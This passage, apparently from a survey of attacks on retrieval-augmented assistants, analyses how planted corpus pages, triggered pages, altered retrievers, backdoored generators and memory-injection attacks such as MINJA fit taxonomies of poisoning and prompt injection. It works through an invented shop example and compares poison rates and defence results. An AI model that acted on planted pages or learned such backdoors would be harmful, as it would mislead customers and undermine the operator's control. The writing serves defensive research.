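The attacker plants a page after training has ended and before the customer asks anything. The page may then sit in the corpus for months without affecting an answer. A survey that divides attacks only into training and inference has no category for this period, so the attack has to go under whichever phase seems closer. Xu and Parhi put it under training, presumably because the attacker prepares data in advance. Zhou and colleagues put it under inference because the model is already finished.

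| Case | While someone trains the models | Before the question | When the customer asks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false page | Nothing | The attacker adds the page | The assistant gives the false warranty period | The page keeps working until the shop deletes it |
| B: triggered page | Nothing | The attacker adds the page | The retriever returns the page because the question names Norvik | The page keeps working until the shop deletes it |
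| C: page with a command | Nothing | The attacker adds the page | The assistant recommends the attacker's site | The page keeps working until the shop deletes it |
| D: altered retriever and page | The attacker trains the retriever | The attacker adds the page | The retriever returns the page because the question contains the phrase | The retriever stays altered even if the shop deletes the page |
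| E: altered generator | The attacker trains the generator | Nothing | The generator misbehaves because the question contains the phrase | The backdoor lasts until the shop replaces the generator |
| A, with the corpus reused | Nothing | The attacker adds the page | The assistant gives the false warranty period | The shop trains a new generator on the corpus or on past answers, and deleting the page may no longer help |

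Case D is hard to place even with a third phase for filling the corpus, because the attacker acts twice, perhaps months apart, and a single label covers only one of those actions.

The phases are even harder to separate when agents write to their own memory. Xu and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only sends queries and never edits the memory directly. The queries lead the agent to store harmful records, which it may later retrieve when someone else asks for help. Because these queries are both preparation for the attack and normal use of the agent, "before the question" and "when the customer asks" overlap.

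### When the shop trains on its own corpus

In the last row of the timeline, the attack changes category without the attacker doing anything more. If the shop fine-tunes a new generator on the documents in its corpus, the false warranty page becomes training data. The attack then meets even the strict definitions of data poisoning, including NIST's, which it didn't meet while the page was only in the corpus.

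A single poisoned page would probably have little effect through training. In a corpus of 10,000 documents, it makes up only 0.01%. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack that reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of a training set, and they present that as unusually effective. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a page that is enough for retrieval may be far too little for training.

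Training on the assistant's past answers is more dangerous, because retrieval can repeat one page's false claim in many answers. Suppose the shop collects 10,000 conversations, of which 500 are about the warranty, and the assistant gave the false period in 60% of those. The training set then contains 300 false answers, or 3% of the total. Fendley and colleagues report that 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to shift a model's views in one experiment. In studies that poisoned human feedback, one attack needed at least 5% of the data and another as little as 1%. The shop's figures of 300 examples and 3% fall within these ranges, so the new generator might well learn the false period. If it did, deleting the page would not remove the false answer from the weights.

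The same process could turn case B into a backdoor under both definitions. If one question in 50 names Norvik and the planted page makes the assistant refuse 85% of those, the 10,000 conversations contain 170 refusals to answer questions about that brand and few other refusals. A generator trained on these conversations could learn to refuse when it sees the name, even when no document is involved. The attacker would have created something like case E without tampering directly with the training process.

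The shop's numbers are invented, but an experiment that Fendley and colleagues describe supports the general idea. Weeks and colleagues studied chatbots that learn from their conversations after release. They talked to the chatbots in a toxic way, which introduced toxic behaviour into the models at the next update, and they could control how much. Fendley and colleagues count this as a poisoning attack, although the attackers only used the chatbot as any customer could. They therefore define poisoning by whether the weights change, whatever access the attacker has. The experiment had no retriever or corpus, so we can't use it to estimate how much a planted page would spread.

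A shop can avoid the problem by rechecking documents and logged answers before it trains on them. Recording which pages the generator read for each answer would also help, since the shop could then drop every conversation that used a page it later found to be false.

### Corpus poisoning as a way to deliver prompt injection

Researchers who propose defences also disagree about how corpus poisoning relates to prompt injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* treats "knowledge base poisoning" as one of two ways to deliver an indirect prompt injection. The attacker uses a legitimate channel to submit a document containing instructions that human reviewers can't see. The other way is to publish a web page and wait for the system to index it. The paper excludes data poisoning, which it defines as an attack on a model's weights.

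The false warranty page fits neither definition. It contains no instructions, so it isn't knowledge base poisoning, and it changes no weights, so it isn't data poisoning. It could still fall under "behavioural manipulation" in the framework's list of attacker goals, since that goal includes misinformation. But an attack with that goal counts as successful only if standard content moderation flags the answer. Moderation filters are designed to catch content such as threats or abuse, not claims about a five-year warranty. An evaluation that follows these rules could therefore include case A and still record no successful attacks.

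Other researchers treat retrieval poisoning and prompt injection as separate attacks. Lu and colleagues distinguish ToxicRAG's planted falsehoods from prompt injection, and Zou and colleagues compare PoisonedRAG with prompt injection as a competing method.

Both sides agree that the document arrives through the corpus. The layered framework uses "poisoning" for that route and "injection" for what the document does once it arrives. Zou and colleagues use "poisoning" for the attack itself, whether the planted text contains a falsehood or an instruction. The framework's usage is reasonable for a defence meant to stop documents from overriding the operator's policy, as long as nobody assumes the defence's results also apply to pages that state falsehoods.

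### How the sorting rule changes the numbers

When people use surveys to count attacks, the totals for each phase depend on how the survey classifies them. Xu and Parhi's table of backdoor and data poisoning attacks has 22 entries, all under the training phase. Zhou and colleagues put at least six of the same attacks in the inference phase: PoisonedRAG, BadChain, ICLAttack, TrojLLM, BALD and an attack through the instructions of customised chatbots. By their rule, at most 16 of the 22 would count as training-phase attacks. A funder who wanted to know whether research neglects attacks on finished models could reach opposite conclusions from the same papers, depending on which classification they used.

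Categories also suggest properties that their members may not have. Zhou and colleagues say that inference-phase attacks take place in black-box settings, where the attacker doesn't know the model's inner workings. But Xu and colleagues list AgentPoison as white-box, and its designers assumed access to the weights of the agent's encoder when they searched for triggers. A reader who relied on the phase alone would underestimate what the attacker has to know.

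Comparisons of efficiency are even easier to get wrong. Fendley and colleagues define the poison rate as

PR = poisoned training examples / all training examples

Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a corpus of 2.7 million, a rate of about 0.0002% by the same formula. That is nearly 800 times lower than the 0.145% of the very efficient training attack, so researchers who put both under "poisoning" in a survey might conclude that attacks on a corpus are hundreds of times more efficient.

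The two rates measure different things. A model in training learns from the whole dataset, so the share of poisoned examples matters a lot. In one attack that Fendley and colleagues discuss, success rose steeply as the poison rate went from 1% to 5%, then levelled off. A retriever passes on only the closest few passages, so success depends on how many good passages compete with the planted ones. If the shop doubled its corpus by adding pages about gardening, the poison rate would halve, but the false warranty page would work as well as before. For attacks on a corpus, the number of planted texts per target question and the number of passages retrieved are more informative than the poison rate.

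The sorting rule can also change how good a defence looks. A related problem, described in the layered framework, is that overall success rates combine attacks that work very differently. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, SecAlign++ worked far better against plain instructions than against false passages. If a survey counts only the instructions as prompt injection, the defence prevents about 90% of the injections that would otherwise succeed. If the survey follows NIST and also counts false passages, in equal numbers, the defence lowers average attack success from 65% to 31.5%, preventing only about half.
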